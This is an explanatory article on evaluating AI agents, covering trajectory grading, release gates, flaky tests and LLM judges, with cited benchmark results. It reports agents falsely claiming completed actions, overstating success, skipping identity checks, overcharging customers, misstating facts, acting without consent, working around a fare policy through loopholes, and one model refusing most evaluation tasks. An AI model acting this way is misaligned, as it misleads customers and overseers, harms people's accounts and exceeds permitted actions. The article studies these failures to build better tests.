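# Testing AI agents for reliability: trajectory evaluation and deterministic offline suites as release gates

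## What is an agent test, and what is a release gate?

An AI agent is a language model together with code that lets it call tools and act over several steps. A chatbot answers questions with text, but an agent can also look up an order, edit a file or send money, and the model's output at each step determines what happens next. Companies use agents for customer support, programming and office work, and often change them by swapping in a newer model, rewording an instruction or adding a tool. Any of these changes can break something that worked before.

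Software teams have long handled that problem with regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken existing behaviour, and release gates, which block a new version unless its test results meet a stated standard. Teams developed both for programs that always do the same thing when given the same input. An agent may take a different path each time it gets the same task, which accounts for much of the difficulty of testing agents.

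### The agent loop

A language model turns text into more text. It cannot open a database or charge a card. The code around it does that, and the usual name for this code is the agent harness (some people say scaffold). The harness runs a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* sets out for the company's coding agent and which Anthropic's documentation describes in much the same terms for its own:

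1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will get: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's message.
2. The model produces a response. This may be a message to the user, or it may be a tool call, which names a tool and gives the inputs for it.
3. If the response contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool and collects the result.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the context and sends the whole thing, now longer, back to the model.
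5. When a response arrives with no tool call in it, the loop ends and the user gets the final message.

Codex also adds the model's reasoning back to the context (InfoQ, 2026), so the context grows with every pass. OpenAI points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user, enough to exhaust the context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can use at once.

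This growth also matters for testing because the model's output at each step becomes part of its input at the next, so an early misreading carries forward. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe single flawed steps whose effects compound and become visible only at the end of a run. Runs to fix a reported problem in a software project often exceed 40 steps.

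### A refund that never happened

Take an online shop with a support agent. Before it refunds anything the agent must verify the customer's identity, read the order and apply the refund policy. A customer asks for the money back on a pair of headphones, order 1182. One run might go like this:

| Step | Output of the model | Result from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `verify_identity` with email and postcode | Match |
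| 2 | Calls `get_order` for order 1182 | Headphones $60, shipping $6, delivered 9 days ago |
| 3 | Calls `get_refund_policy` | Item price refundable within 30 days; shipping not refundable |
| 4 | Calls `issue_refund` for $66 | Error: amount above the refundable $60; no refund created |
| 5 | Closing message: the refund has gone through and will arrive in a few days | None; the loop ends |

The shop's database has no refund for order 1182. The customer received a polite message and will wait for money that nobody sent. A second call for $60 would have fixed this.

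Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, defines terms for testing such a run. The *task* is the test case, which here consists of this request, a database in a defined starting state, and a success criterion. A *trial* is one attempt at the task. The *trajectory* (also called a transcript or trace) is the full ordered record of the trial, here all five rows with every input and result. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, here the contents of the shop's database. A *grader* scores the trajectory or the outcome. It can be code, a person, or another language model, called an LLM judge.

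The *evaluation harness* sets up the tasks, starts the trials, records them, runs the graders and adds up the results. Unlike the agent harness, which is part of the product that customers use, the evaluation harness is used only by the testers. The model can do nothing in the shop without its agent harness, so any score measures the model and the agent harness together.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, write the idea of a task down more exactly. They built a benchmark, a shared set of test tasks, out of 507 pieces of business work such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each task is a tuple (b₀, g, T, U, C): the starting state of the database, the customer's goal, the tools, a simulated customer, and a set of checks c₁ to cₘ. Every check returns 0 or 1, and the verdict on a trial is their product:

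V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

A trial therefore fails if any check fails. In the headphones example, one check might look for a $60 refund on order 1182, and another might confirm that no other customer's record has changed. The trial in the table scores 0 on the first check, regardless of what the agent promised in its closing message.

Failures of this kind are common. Li and colleagues sorted failed trials by type and classed 79.9% of them, on average across models, as "tool usage" failures. In these, the agent did not recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as though the action had worked. Users encounter them too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' accounts of work that agents had botched, and found that 679 reports (10.3%) concerned an agent's false account of its own actions. One user found that one of 15 files had never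 changed, although the agent had reported that it had.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims in its study, or 69.3%, overstated the success of the task. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents' reports overstate success in general.

A change of verb tense can make an agent's claim unsupported. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, a customer has repaid a loan and the bank must release its lien, its legal claim on the customer's property. One attempt produced a letter saying the lien "is being released", and another produced a letter saying it "has been released". In both cases, the records showed only a request to the department that releases liens. The benchmark accepts the first wording and marks the second as an unsupported claim.

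Some direct evidence suggests that an agent's assessment of its own work is unreliable, though relying on it would be easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment by Park and Choi that kept an agent and its tools fixed and varied the information available to the evaluator. The agent reported progress in all 54 cycles of attempted improvement, but 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. A gate that relied on the agent's verdict let all 54 through. One experiment of this size cannot establish a general rate, but it is a good reason to have the grader read the database instead of relying on the agent's report.

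### Regression tests, gates and flaky tests

Ziftci and Cavalcanti's *De-Flake Your Tests* describes the usual routine at Google, where both worked. A developer changes some code and runs the regression suite, the accumulated tests of what the program already does. The developer submits the change if every test passes and investigates if one fails. At release time, the new version likewise goes out only if every test in the suite passes.

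That is a release gate in its simplest form. Microsoft's *Explore release gates* defines a gate more generally as any condition that must hold before deployment continues. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) applies the idea to applications built on language models, using a fixed rule to decide from test results whether to promote the version, hold it, or roll back.

The routine assumes, as Ziftci and Cavalcanti state outright, that a test run twice on unchanged code in the same configuration gives the same result. Tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code are called flaky. Common causes are parts of a program that run at the same time and finish in varying order, and slow responses from outside services.

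Even a low rate of flaky results can cause serious problems. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. About 84% of the changes from passing to failing at Google involved a flaky test. A project with 1,000 tests could expect about 15 spurious failures on each release attempt, and developers who had seen many false alarms began to dismiss real failures.

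Ten years later, the problem is still there. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 649 projects within OpenStack, a large family of open-source programs, and found that 55% had flaky tests that also disrupted other projects. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) drew on more than 450,000 automated test runs and could attribute a cause to only 42% of the flaky tests it collected, even with both the test code and the log.

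The usual remedy is to run the test again. Google's system lets developers label a test as flaky, and then counts it as passed if at least one of several runs passes.

### Why "same input, same output" fails for an agent

The simplest software test feeds in a fixed input and compares the output with a stored answer. The refund agent, however, may begin its closing message with an apology in one trial and not in the next, or read the policy before the order in one and after it in another. The customer gets the $60 either way, but a test that compares text or steps with a stored copy will fail at least one of two trials that differ. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for an agent, in statistical terms, as a range of acceptable behaviour rather than the single right value expected of ordinary software.

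Loosening the comparison doesn't fix the problem. A test that only looks for the word "refund" in the last message would pass the trial in the table, even though no refund took place.

A test can set fixed conditions on the result. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends an unchanging regression suite that checks for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal, but lets the wording vary. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) went further in *τ-bench*, an early benchmark of shop and airline support agents, and wrote each task so that only one final database state could be correct. The conversation can vary and the agent can look up anything, as long as it makes the correct changes to the database.

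If a task doesn't state which payment method the simulated customer prefers, the right answer differs from trial to trial. The team ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with low success rates, partly to catch ambiguities like this.

Even with a well-posed task and a sound check, the result can change from one trial to the next. Huo and colleagues compare this to flakiness. Rerunning a flaky test until it passes makes sense when the variation is a nuisance in the test, but it does harm with an agent, because the variation is usually in the product. Suppose the support agent has a two-in-three chance of completing the refund in each independent trial. A rule that requires at least one pass in three attempts will approve the agent 96% of the time, even though a third of customers won't get their money. The probability that all three trials succeed, called pass^3, is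 about 30%, which is much closer to what the shop needs to know.

An agent's behavior can also change when its code doesn't. *AgentAssay* (2026) opens with an illustrative company whose agent sends 93% of support tickets to the right place on Monday. By Wednesday it sends only 71% correctly, because the model's supplier has updated the model without notice, though the company has changed no code. The older definitions allow for this. imbus' glossary entry *regression testing* reproduces the wording of an international standard, under which regression testing follows changes to the software "or to its operational environment".

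That clause matters a lot for agents. Jarmak advises treating the fully specified system as the thing under test, and recording the model version, instructions, tool definitions and surrounding code with every result. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) likewise call for retesting the affected parts whenever any of these changes, since evidence about the old configuration may not apply to the new one.

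### Capability suites and regression suites

A suite is a collection of tasks, and Anthropic's guide distinguishes two types. A capability suite measures what an agent can do that it could not do before. It should start with a low pass rate, because tasks the agent already handles leave no room for improvement. A regression suite checks that the agent can still do what it used to do. Its pass rate should stay close to 100%, so that any drop means something has broken.

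The shop might put its awkward cases in the capability suite, such as a customer who paid half by gift card or one who has already returned one item of three. The plain $60 refund belongs in the regression suite. Once the agent handles gift cards dependably, those tasks "graduate", in Anthropic's word, to the regression suite, which checks that the agent hasn't lost abilities it had.

The distinction matters because a capability suite makes a poor release gate. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested, passed 66.5% of trials on their benchmark. It would never pass a gate that required success on every task. It would pass a gate that required 66% overall, but so could a version that had lost the ability to handle plain refunds and gained a few hotel bookings. The loss of one task is easier to notice on a suite where nearly everything passes. Such a suite doesn't measure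 progress, however, so a team that wants to know whether a new model is better, as well as no worse, needs both kinds.

### Three things that can be deterministic

A process is deterministic if the same starting point always leads to the same result. People who build agent tests apply the word to three different things.

The first is the grader. Code that checks the database for a $60 refund on order 1182 always gives the same verdict on the same data, but an LLM judge that scores the politeness of the closing message may give identical text different scores.

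Another is the environment, which includes the database, the tools and anyone the agent talks to. If every trial starts from the same copy of the shop's records, and `issue_refund` always has the same effect on them, that part of the environment is deterministic. A live payment service isn't deterministic, and neither is a simulated customer whose lines come from a language model.

Then there is the model inside the agent, which may respond differently to the same context.

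τ-bench shows how these come apart within one benchmark. Its grader is a fixed comparison of databases. Its tools are ordinary program functions that always change the records in the same way. Its customer is a language model whose messages vary from trial to trial, and so do the responses of the agent under test. Yao and colleagues wanted that variation, since it let them measure how consistently an agent handles the same request. The benchmark of Li and colleagues has a similar mix, with an exact reset before each trial, executable checks at the end, and a simulated customer who may reply differently each time.

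A suite can have any one of the three without the others. An exact database check can grade a conversation in which everything else varied. A freely varying model can run in a perfectly reset shop, with an LLM judge to score it. A team can also hold the model's side constant by replaying recorded responses, while the tools it calls are live and change from hour to hour. Calling a suite deterministic without saying which part is fixed therefore leaves out what a tester most needs to know. If only the grader and the shop's records are fixed, a single run gives a repeatable verdict on one sample of the agent's behaviour, but the next sample may get a different verdict.

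## What does the path reveal that the final result hides?

A database check catches a refund that the agent reported but never made, because the shop's records contradict the agent's message. It can't detect a skipped step that leaves the records looking correct. Suppose the agent skips `verify_identity`, reads the order and the policy, and refunds $60 to whoever is typing. The records show a $60 refund on order 1182 and no other change, so the trial passes, although the agent never checked whether it was dealing with the customer.

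Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run in which the agent reaches the correct final state but breaks a rule on the way. Testers have to read the trajectory to find one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) contrasts this with a false success, in which the task fails but the agent claims it succeeded.

### How common is corrupt success?

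In one τ-bench trial, an airline customer asked to move from basic economy to economy. The agent quoted a difference of $69 without looking up the economy fare, and the customer agreed to pay it. The agent then charged $209 to the customer's gift card and mentioned the larger sum only afterwards. The final records showed the right cabin, passenger, bags and payment card, so the trial received full marks.

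Another customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but still described the customer as a "Gold member" in a note when it passed the case to a human colleague. The benchmark checked only that the agent had opened the profile and left the database unchanged. A colleague who trusted the note could have paid compensation that the airline didn't owe.

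Cao and colleagues found such cases by adding six checks to τ-bench's own verdict. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the shop and airline tasks four times. An LLM judge, also GPT-5, then read the company's policy, the expected answer and the whole trajectory, and answered six questions:

- Did the agent's actions comply with the policy?
- Did the agent describe the policy correctly?
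- Did the actions it claimed match its tool calls?
- Did the facts it gave match the tool results?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer every direct question, or explain why not?

As in Li and colleagues' benchmark, one failed check fails the whole trial, so a single misstatement turns a success into a failure.

| Domain and model | Success on τ-bench | Success with all six checks | Share of successes lost |
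|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Shop, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Shop, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on outcomes but loses to it once the six checks apply, so a team that looked only at outcomes would pick the wrong one. Consistency is also lower with the checks. GPT-5 completed 58% of shop tasks in all four trials, but only 24% without a violation in any of them.

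The team read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. The judge evidently raised few false alarms, but this review didn't measure how many violations the judge missed. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring is severe, because it penalises a wrong baggage allowance as heavily as an unauthorised charge.

The share depends heavily on which rules count. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) looked for breaches of encoded policy clauses on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, and found very few among successful trials: 10 of 189 in one set and 1 of 152 in another. It explains that a forbidden change to the database usually makes the final state wrong too, so the ordinary outcome check already catches it. (It also cites runs of a different model in which 17 of 98 successes broke a clause.)

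False statements to a customer leave no such mark. In Cao and colleagues' airline cases, misstatements of policy or data made up about 65% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations and 55% of Mistral-Large-3's. I expect an outcome check to be much better at catching forbidden actions than false statements, and these two sets of results fit that.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested newer models and graded them without an LLM judge. Its agents help patients get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and ordering it. As each action happens, the simulation checks whether the agent has permission, whether it has evidence for the facts it relies on, and whether the case prohibits the action. Fourteen models made three attempts at each of 47 cases. They reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 trials, but broke a rule in 254 of those 921 trials (28%).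 The most common fault, in 164 trials, was acting without a necessary permission, such as the patient's consent.

Claude Opus 5 reached all required outcomes in 81.6% of its trials and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%. Once the rules counted, both passed 52.5%.

### Perfect scores with broken rules

A company's instructions to its agent already contain many rules that a tester could check. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract them. For the airline in τ²-bench, AgentPex found 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order and combination of steps. It also predicts a plan of tool calls for each task, and LLM judges then compare the agent's trajectory with the rules and the plan.

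Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 trajectories from three older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect τ²-bench score on 58 of its trajectories, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%). The counts by type cover all the trajectories, including those that failed:

| Violation | Count |
|---|---|
| Message to the customer and tool call in the same turn | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 449, GPT-4.1 29, o4-mini 0 |
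| No check of the records after changing them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30, the most of the three |
| Arithmetic without the required calculator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 |
| Subjective comment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7, the others 0 |
| Several tool calls in one turn | GPT-4.1 7, the others 0 |
| Skipped authentication of the customer | o4-mini 7, the others 0 |

The 83% is less alarming than it sounds because most of Claude's violations consisted of talking to the customer while calling a tool, which the instructions forbid but which seldom does harm. In one trial with a perfect score, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings and remarked that the itinerary "now makes more sense". AgentPex flagged the remark as a subjective comment and also marked the agent down for not rereading the records afterwards, a step that came from AgentPex's own predicted plan.

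The seven skipped authentications matter far more, because o4-mini then changed accounts without confirming whose they were. Outcome scores didn't reveal this, since o4-mini succeeded on 38.6% of its trajectories and GPT-4.1 on 37.5%. A single count of violations would also have hidden it, because those from Claude's harmless habit would have far outnumbered the rest.

Sharma and colleagues ask whether some disobedience is desirable. An agent that writes "$248 + $259 = $507" without calling the calculator it was told to use saves time and gets the sum right. They suggest that developers mark which instructions are mandatory and which are advice, because an ordinary prompt mixes the two.

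### Lucky passes and misread failures

Some trials pass by luck. In one τ-bench task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. Mistral-Large-3 offered to cancel it anyway, and the customer accepted, but the conversation ended before the agent called the tool. The trial passed because the task required the database to stay unchanged, and it did.

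GPT-5 handled the same customer much better and passed by luck too. It refused the cancellation and found a new flight for $186, which the policy allowed it to book. The customer said yes, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message. If GPT-5 had made the booking, it would have failed, because the task counted any change to the database as an error.

An agent can also succeed by taking a shortcut that won't be available in real use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs a program by copying the fix from the project's history. The tests pass, but this is little evidence that the agent could repair a new fault.

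Transcripts of failed runs also need to be read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave nine models 71 security tasks. In each task, the agent had to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports what the institute's staff found in them that the pass rates didn't show.

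About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which AISI calls B4, were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In those, 95% of the agent's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 mostly entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These attempts all counted as failures in the pass rate. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

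The transcripts also pointed to problems in the test setup. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. Whenever a message had no tool call, the harness prompted the model to continue, which cluttered its context. Two other models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to high. UK AISI doesn't know how many more tasks the models would have solved without these faults. But the same analysis found that hardly any tool calls failed because the harness couldn't parse them, and that no transcript was short enough to suggest a lucky guess or a broken grader.

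An agent's pass rate can fall because it has started refusing tasks or because it has lost the ability to do them. These problems need different fixes, but a team can't tell from the pass rate alone which one it has.

### The case for grading the result

Anthropic's engineers write that it's often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". They say test designers are often inclined to require particular tool calls in a particular order, which makes tests brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches the designers hadn't anticipated. This problem should get worse as models improve, since a stronger model is more likely to find a route nobody thought of.

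Kirgis and colleagues argue against a broader version of this view, that "a win is a win". It holds that success by an unforeseen shortcut is a sign of ability, that evaluators should not dictate an agent's methods, and that they can test for dangerous or costly actions separately.

Anthropic's example is a flight-booking task from τ²-bench that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding what the engineers call a better solution for the user. Anthropic's system card for the model, a report published with its release, gives the details. The simulated airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy bookings, and the benchmark expected the agent to refuse. Opus 4.5 found two ways round:

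- It cancelled the booking and made a new one, on the reasoning that this wasn't a modification.
- It upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, where the policy permits changes, and then changed the flight. It could downgrade the ticket again afterwards.

The system card is more ambivalent than the engineers' guide. It credits the model with close reading and concern for distressed customers, but says the behaviour conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any way to make a modification, the behaviour stopped. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks and 87.8% on a corrected version, though the corrections also fixed faults unrelated to the loopholes.

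This example is an odd argument against grading the path. τ²-bench compares the final database and the agent's final communication with the expected ones, so Opus 4.5 failed because its *result* was unexpected. A grader that checked each step against the literal policy would have passed it. The designers assumed that the task had only one acceptable outcome, which may have been a mistake. Under the same assumption, GPT-5 would have failed for booking that $186 flight.

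### A fixed order and a rule that no path may break

Anthropic's engineers don't follow their own advice strictly, and they are right not to. Their sample grader for a refund checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, but it also requires a call to `verify_identity` and a refund of no more than $100. They also tell teams to read the transcripts of many trials. They object to prescribing a sequence of steps, and most of the rules that Cao and colleagues or Vasudevan and colleagues check don't prescribe one.

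The headphones show how much room there is between the two. A correct refund takes four calls, which can come in 24 different orders. A test that insists on the designer's sequence accepts one of them. The shop's actual rule accepts the six in which the refund comes last, and if the shop also forbids opening an order before the identity check, three remain. The identity rule itself says only this:

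For every step t at which the agent calls `issue_refund`, `verify_identity` returned a match at some earlier step s < t.

The agent can do anything else in between, including things the designer never imagined. Vasudevan and colleagues built their whole benchmark this way. A case may have several acceptable end states, the agent may take any permitted route to one of them, and software confirms in advance that at least one safe route exists.

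Better tasks would let outcome checks catch some of the violations that otherwise show only in the path. In a suite where every simulated customer is genuine, skipping the identity check never changes the result. In a task with an impostor, the refund is the wrong outcome, so an outcome check can catch it. Any team that cares about a rule should probably write such a task, but it covers only the situation its designer thought of, and some violations leave no trace in the records.

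*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rules an agent can break without any attacker's help into five kinds. In one of its examples, an agent books a hotel when the user only asked for a comparison, and a check of the final state would find the booking. The same check would miss an agent that quotes a $120 room at $90. It would also miss one that sends money without confirming the recipient, if the recipient happens to be right.

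*AGIBenchmark* (2026) keeps the questions apart by scoring a trial on whether the agent reached the goal (G), obeyed the process rules (P) and left the required evidence (E). Each is 0 or 1, and the joint result is J = G × P × E. In one of its illustrations, an agent repairs a program and passes all the tests, but had earlier tried to write to a protected file. It gets G = 1 and P = 0. The gap between the outcome score and the joint score then splits into two parts:

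G − J = G(1 − P) + GP(1 − E)

If 80 of 100 trials reach the goal, but 12 of those break a rule and 8 of the other 68 lack evidence, the joint score is 60%. With this breakdown, a team can see how much of the 20-point drop from 80% comes from broken rules and how much from missing evidence, which it couldn't learn from a single pass rate.

The two views still conflict over rules that exist only to help the agent get the right answer, such as the calculator rule. If the answer is right, failing the trial seems pedantic. Kirgis and colleagues would reply that a test exists to predict behaviour in use, and that a success matters less if a small change would have made the agent fail. An agent that adds two fares correctly without the calculator may make a mistake with seven. That possibility is a good reason to record the violation, but a weak reason to block a release.

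Testers can't grade an agent's use of the loophole until the airline decides whether to allow it. If the airline accepts customers cancelling and rebooking, the task's expected result is wrong and the testers should change it. If it doesn't, the policy needs the clearer wording that Anthropic tried, and an agent that still gets around it should fail.

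## How is a trajectory graded?

The most direct way to grade a trajectory is to compare it with a reference trajectory. The tester lists the tool calls that a correct run should make, and code checks the agent's calls against that list.

Suppose the shop requires its agent to verify the customer's identity before it reads any account data. The reference is:

`verify_identity` → `get_order` → `issue_refund`

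The agent does this instead:

`get_order` → `verify_identity` → `get_order` → `issue_refund`

The agent opened the order before checking the customer's identity, then ran the check, opened the order again and paid the refund. The customer was genuine and the refund was correct, but the agent still broke the rule at its first step.

### Matching a reference path

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, has three matching modes, which ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* defines as follows:

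- `EXACT`, the default, requires the same calls with the same arguments in the same order, and no others.
- `IN_ORDER` requires all the reference calls in the same order, but lets other calls come in between.
- `ANY_ORDER` requires all the reference calls in any order, and also allows extra calls.

Exact match fails the run. In-order match passes it, because the last three calls are exactly the reference, and any-order match passes it too.

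In-order match passes any run that contains the right sequence, regardless of what else the agent did. If the agent had issued the refund right after the identity check, the run would have failed because no `get_order` would have followed `verify_identity`. The run passed only because the agent read the order again after the check, even though this did not undo the first read.

Exact match gives the correct grade here, but for a poor reason. An agent that verifies the customer, reads the order twice and then pays would also fail, even though it broke no rule.

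LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers different modes in its agentevals package. According to LangChain's *Agent Evals*, `strict` requires the same messages and tool calls in the same order, though the wording may differ. `unordered` requires the same set of calls in any order. Despite the similar name, it is stricter than ADK's `ANY_ORDER`, because it fails the shop's run for the extra `get_order`, which `ANY_ORDER` allows. The closest equivalent of `ANY_ORDER` is `superset`, which requires at least the reference calls. `subset` forbids calls beyond the reference.

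None of the four modes enforces the order of calls while allowing extra ones. LangChain's example for `strict` is a policy lookup that must come before an authorisation, but a `strict` test also fails an agent that makes one extra, harmless lookup. A team that moves its tests from one toolkit to the other should therefore check what each mode does, because the verdicts may change even if the agent hasn't.

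Whether an agent passes also depends on the threshold. ADK scores each turn of a conversation 1 or 0 and averages the scores, so an agent that goes wrong in one turn out of five gets 0.8 and still passes if the team has set the threshold at 0.8.

### Partial credit

Precision and recall replace the yes-or-no verdict with two fractions. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines them for tool calls:

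precision = agent's calls that appear in the reference ÷ all the agent's calls

recall = reference calls that appear in the run ÷ all the reference calls

Low precision indicates unnecessary calls, and low recall indicates missing ones. In the shop's run, all four calls appear in the reference and all three reference calls appear in the run, so both scores are 1.0. Neither score depends on the order of the calls, and this way of counting doesn't penalize repeated calls.

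Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, from another maker of agent software, describes a version that does take account of order. It finds the longest sequence of calls that the run and the reference share, allowing gaps, and divides its length L by the length of each. It then combines the two results into a single score, F1:

P = L ÷ length of run, R = L ÷ length of reference, F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Here L = 3, so P = 3/4, R = 1 and F1 ≈ 0.86. The score drops by 0.14 because the agent made four calls when three would do. The agent that verified first and then read the order twice also gets 0.86.

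### Arguments, order and final state

An assertion checks one fact about a run. Assertions don't require a complete reference path, so the agent is free to vary anything the tester doesn't specify.

Some assertions check arguments, the inputs that the agent gives a tool. Comparing only tool names would pass the headphones run, even though the agent requested $66 and the shop's system refused. AgentEvals requires identical arguments by default, which can be too strict. For example, a weather lookup for "san francisco" would fail if the reference has "San Francisco". The AgentEvals documentation shows how to ignore capitalization for that tool, and also how to compare only some arguments or ignore them altogether.

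Pydantic's example of an argument check confirms that `issue_refund` received the right order number. By default, it inspects only the first call that didn't end in an error, and only the arguments the tester listed. A $600 refund on a $60 order would pass, and so would a second refund on the same order. To catch these errors, the tester has to add a check on the amount and a limit on the number of refunds.

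Assertions can also check the order of steps. The previous section's rule covers only `issue_refund`, so it passes both the example and the careful agent, because each checked identity before the refund. The shop's rule here also requires an identity match before any step that reads account data. The example fails this rule because the agent reads account data at step 1, but the careful agent passes.

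The check has to cover the result of `verify_identity` as well as the call. If the result is "no match" and the agent carries on anyway, a matcher that compares only calls will still pass it, because the agent made all the right calls in the right order.

Testers often have to write such rules themselves. In *Solving "Silent Failures" with a Causal Precedence Evaluator for Agent Trajectories*, a LangChain forum user proposed a ready-made evaluator that would check whether the agent called the required tools and whether it called certain tools before others. ADK's documentation shows how to write the rule as a sentence and have an LLM judge decide whether the agent followed it. That works, but a few lines of code can compare the positions of two tool calls and always return the same result for the same trajectory.

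A state check tests only the final state, not the steps the agent took to reach it. Both runs pass because the shop's records show one correct refund in each case.

| Method | Order read before identity check | Identity check, then order read twice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fail | Fail |
| Same calls in any order, no extras | Fail | Fail |
| In-order match, extras allowed | Pass | Pass |
| Any-order match, extras allowed | Pass | Pass |
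| Precision and recall | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| F1 on the shared sequence | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Refund has the right order and amount | Pass | Pass |
| Identity verified before refund | Pass | Pass |
| Identity verified before any account data | **Fail** | **Pass** |
| Final state of the records | Pass | Pass |

Only one of the ten rows separates the run that broke the rule from the run that didn't. Every matching method gives both runs the same score, so changing the matching mode or threshold would not separate them. A team that cares about a rule should test that rule directly.

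### Building an LLM judge

Code can't easily check whether an agent explained a refusal clearly or whether a project's documentation is accurate. For such questions, testers use an LLM judge, which receives the task, some record of the run, and a rubric (a written list of criteria). It returns a verdict and usually an explanation.

A judge can only catch errors that are evident from the information it receives. Pydantic's standard judge gets the agent's input and output but no tool calls. The documentation gives code for adding them, but that code includes only the names of successful calls. A judge set up this way could notice that `get_order` came before `verify_identity`, but not that a refund was for the wrong amount.

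*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by testing judges on agents that operate phone apps. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy was 83.8% with only the final screenshot and 90.8% with 48 screenshots from across the run. Descriptions of the buttons and menus on screen added almost nothing once the judge had enough screenshots, and a simple judge did about as well as elaborate ones that used six times as much text.

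The rubric needs as much care as the input. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and allowing the answer "Unknown", so that the judge doesn't have to make up a verdict when the record is inconclusive. Each criterion should be specific enough that two experts would reach the same verdict, because any grader will apply a vague criterion inconsistently. For example, "The agent told the customer that shipping is not refundable" is a much better criterion than "The agent was helpful".

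ADK turns each criterion into a yes-or-no question, asks the judge several times and takes the majority answer. It then averages the answers across criteria, so an agent that meets four criteria about tone but breaks one about privacy still scores 0.8. A criterion that no run may break should therefore have its own test with a pass mark of 1.0.

Scales with more than two values are also common. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that LLM judges' scores matched people's most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. A release gate needs a pass or a fail, so somebody has to choose the minimum passing score.

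Calibration means checking the judge's grades against those of human experts. Both grade the same sample of recorded runs, and the team reads the cases where they differ. The judge may have missed something, the rubric may have been unclear, or the expert may have been wrong. The team revises the rubric and repeats the comparison, preferably on runs it hasn't used before, since a rubric can overfit the examples used to revise it. Anthropic advises that occasional human review is enough once the judge is dependable.

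### Measured agreement with people

Two studies compared automatic graders with people who labeled whole agent runs as successes or failures. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) used 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents, and Wang and colleagues used 931 runs on phones.

A grader's precision is the share of the runs it passed that actually succeeded, and its recall is the share of successful runs that it passed. "Rule-based" below means the benchmarks' own coded checks, mostly of the final state. The phone figures come from the part of the data where Wang and colleagues compared coded checks and judges directly.

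| Runs | Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Rule-based | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Web | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Web | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Phone | Rule-based | 98.6% | 87.2% |
| Phone | GPT-5-mini | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone | GPT-5.2 | 93.7% | 75.6% |
| Phone | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2% | 93.6% |

In both studies the coded checks had the highest precision, but on the web tasks they rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful, for instance because the agent had found a valid answer that the check's author hadn't listed. Most of the judges made the opposite mistake and passed runs that had failed. About 30% of the runs that GPT-4o passed were failures.

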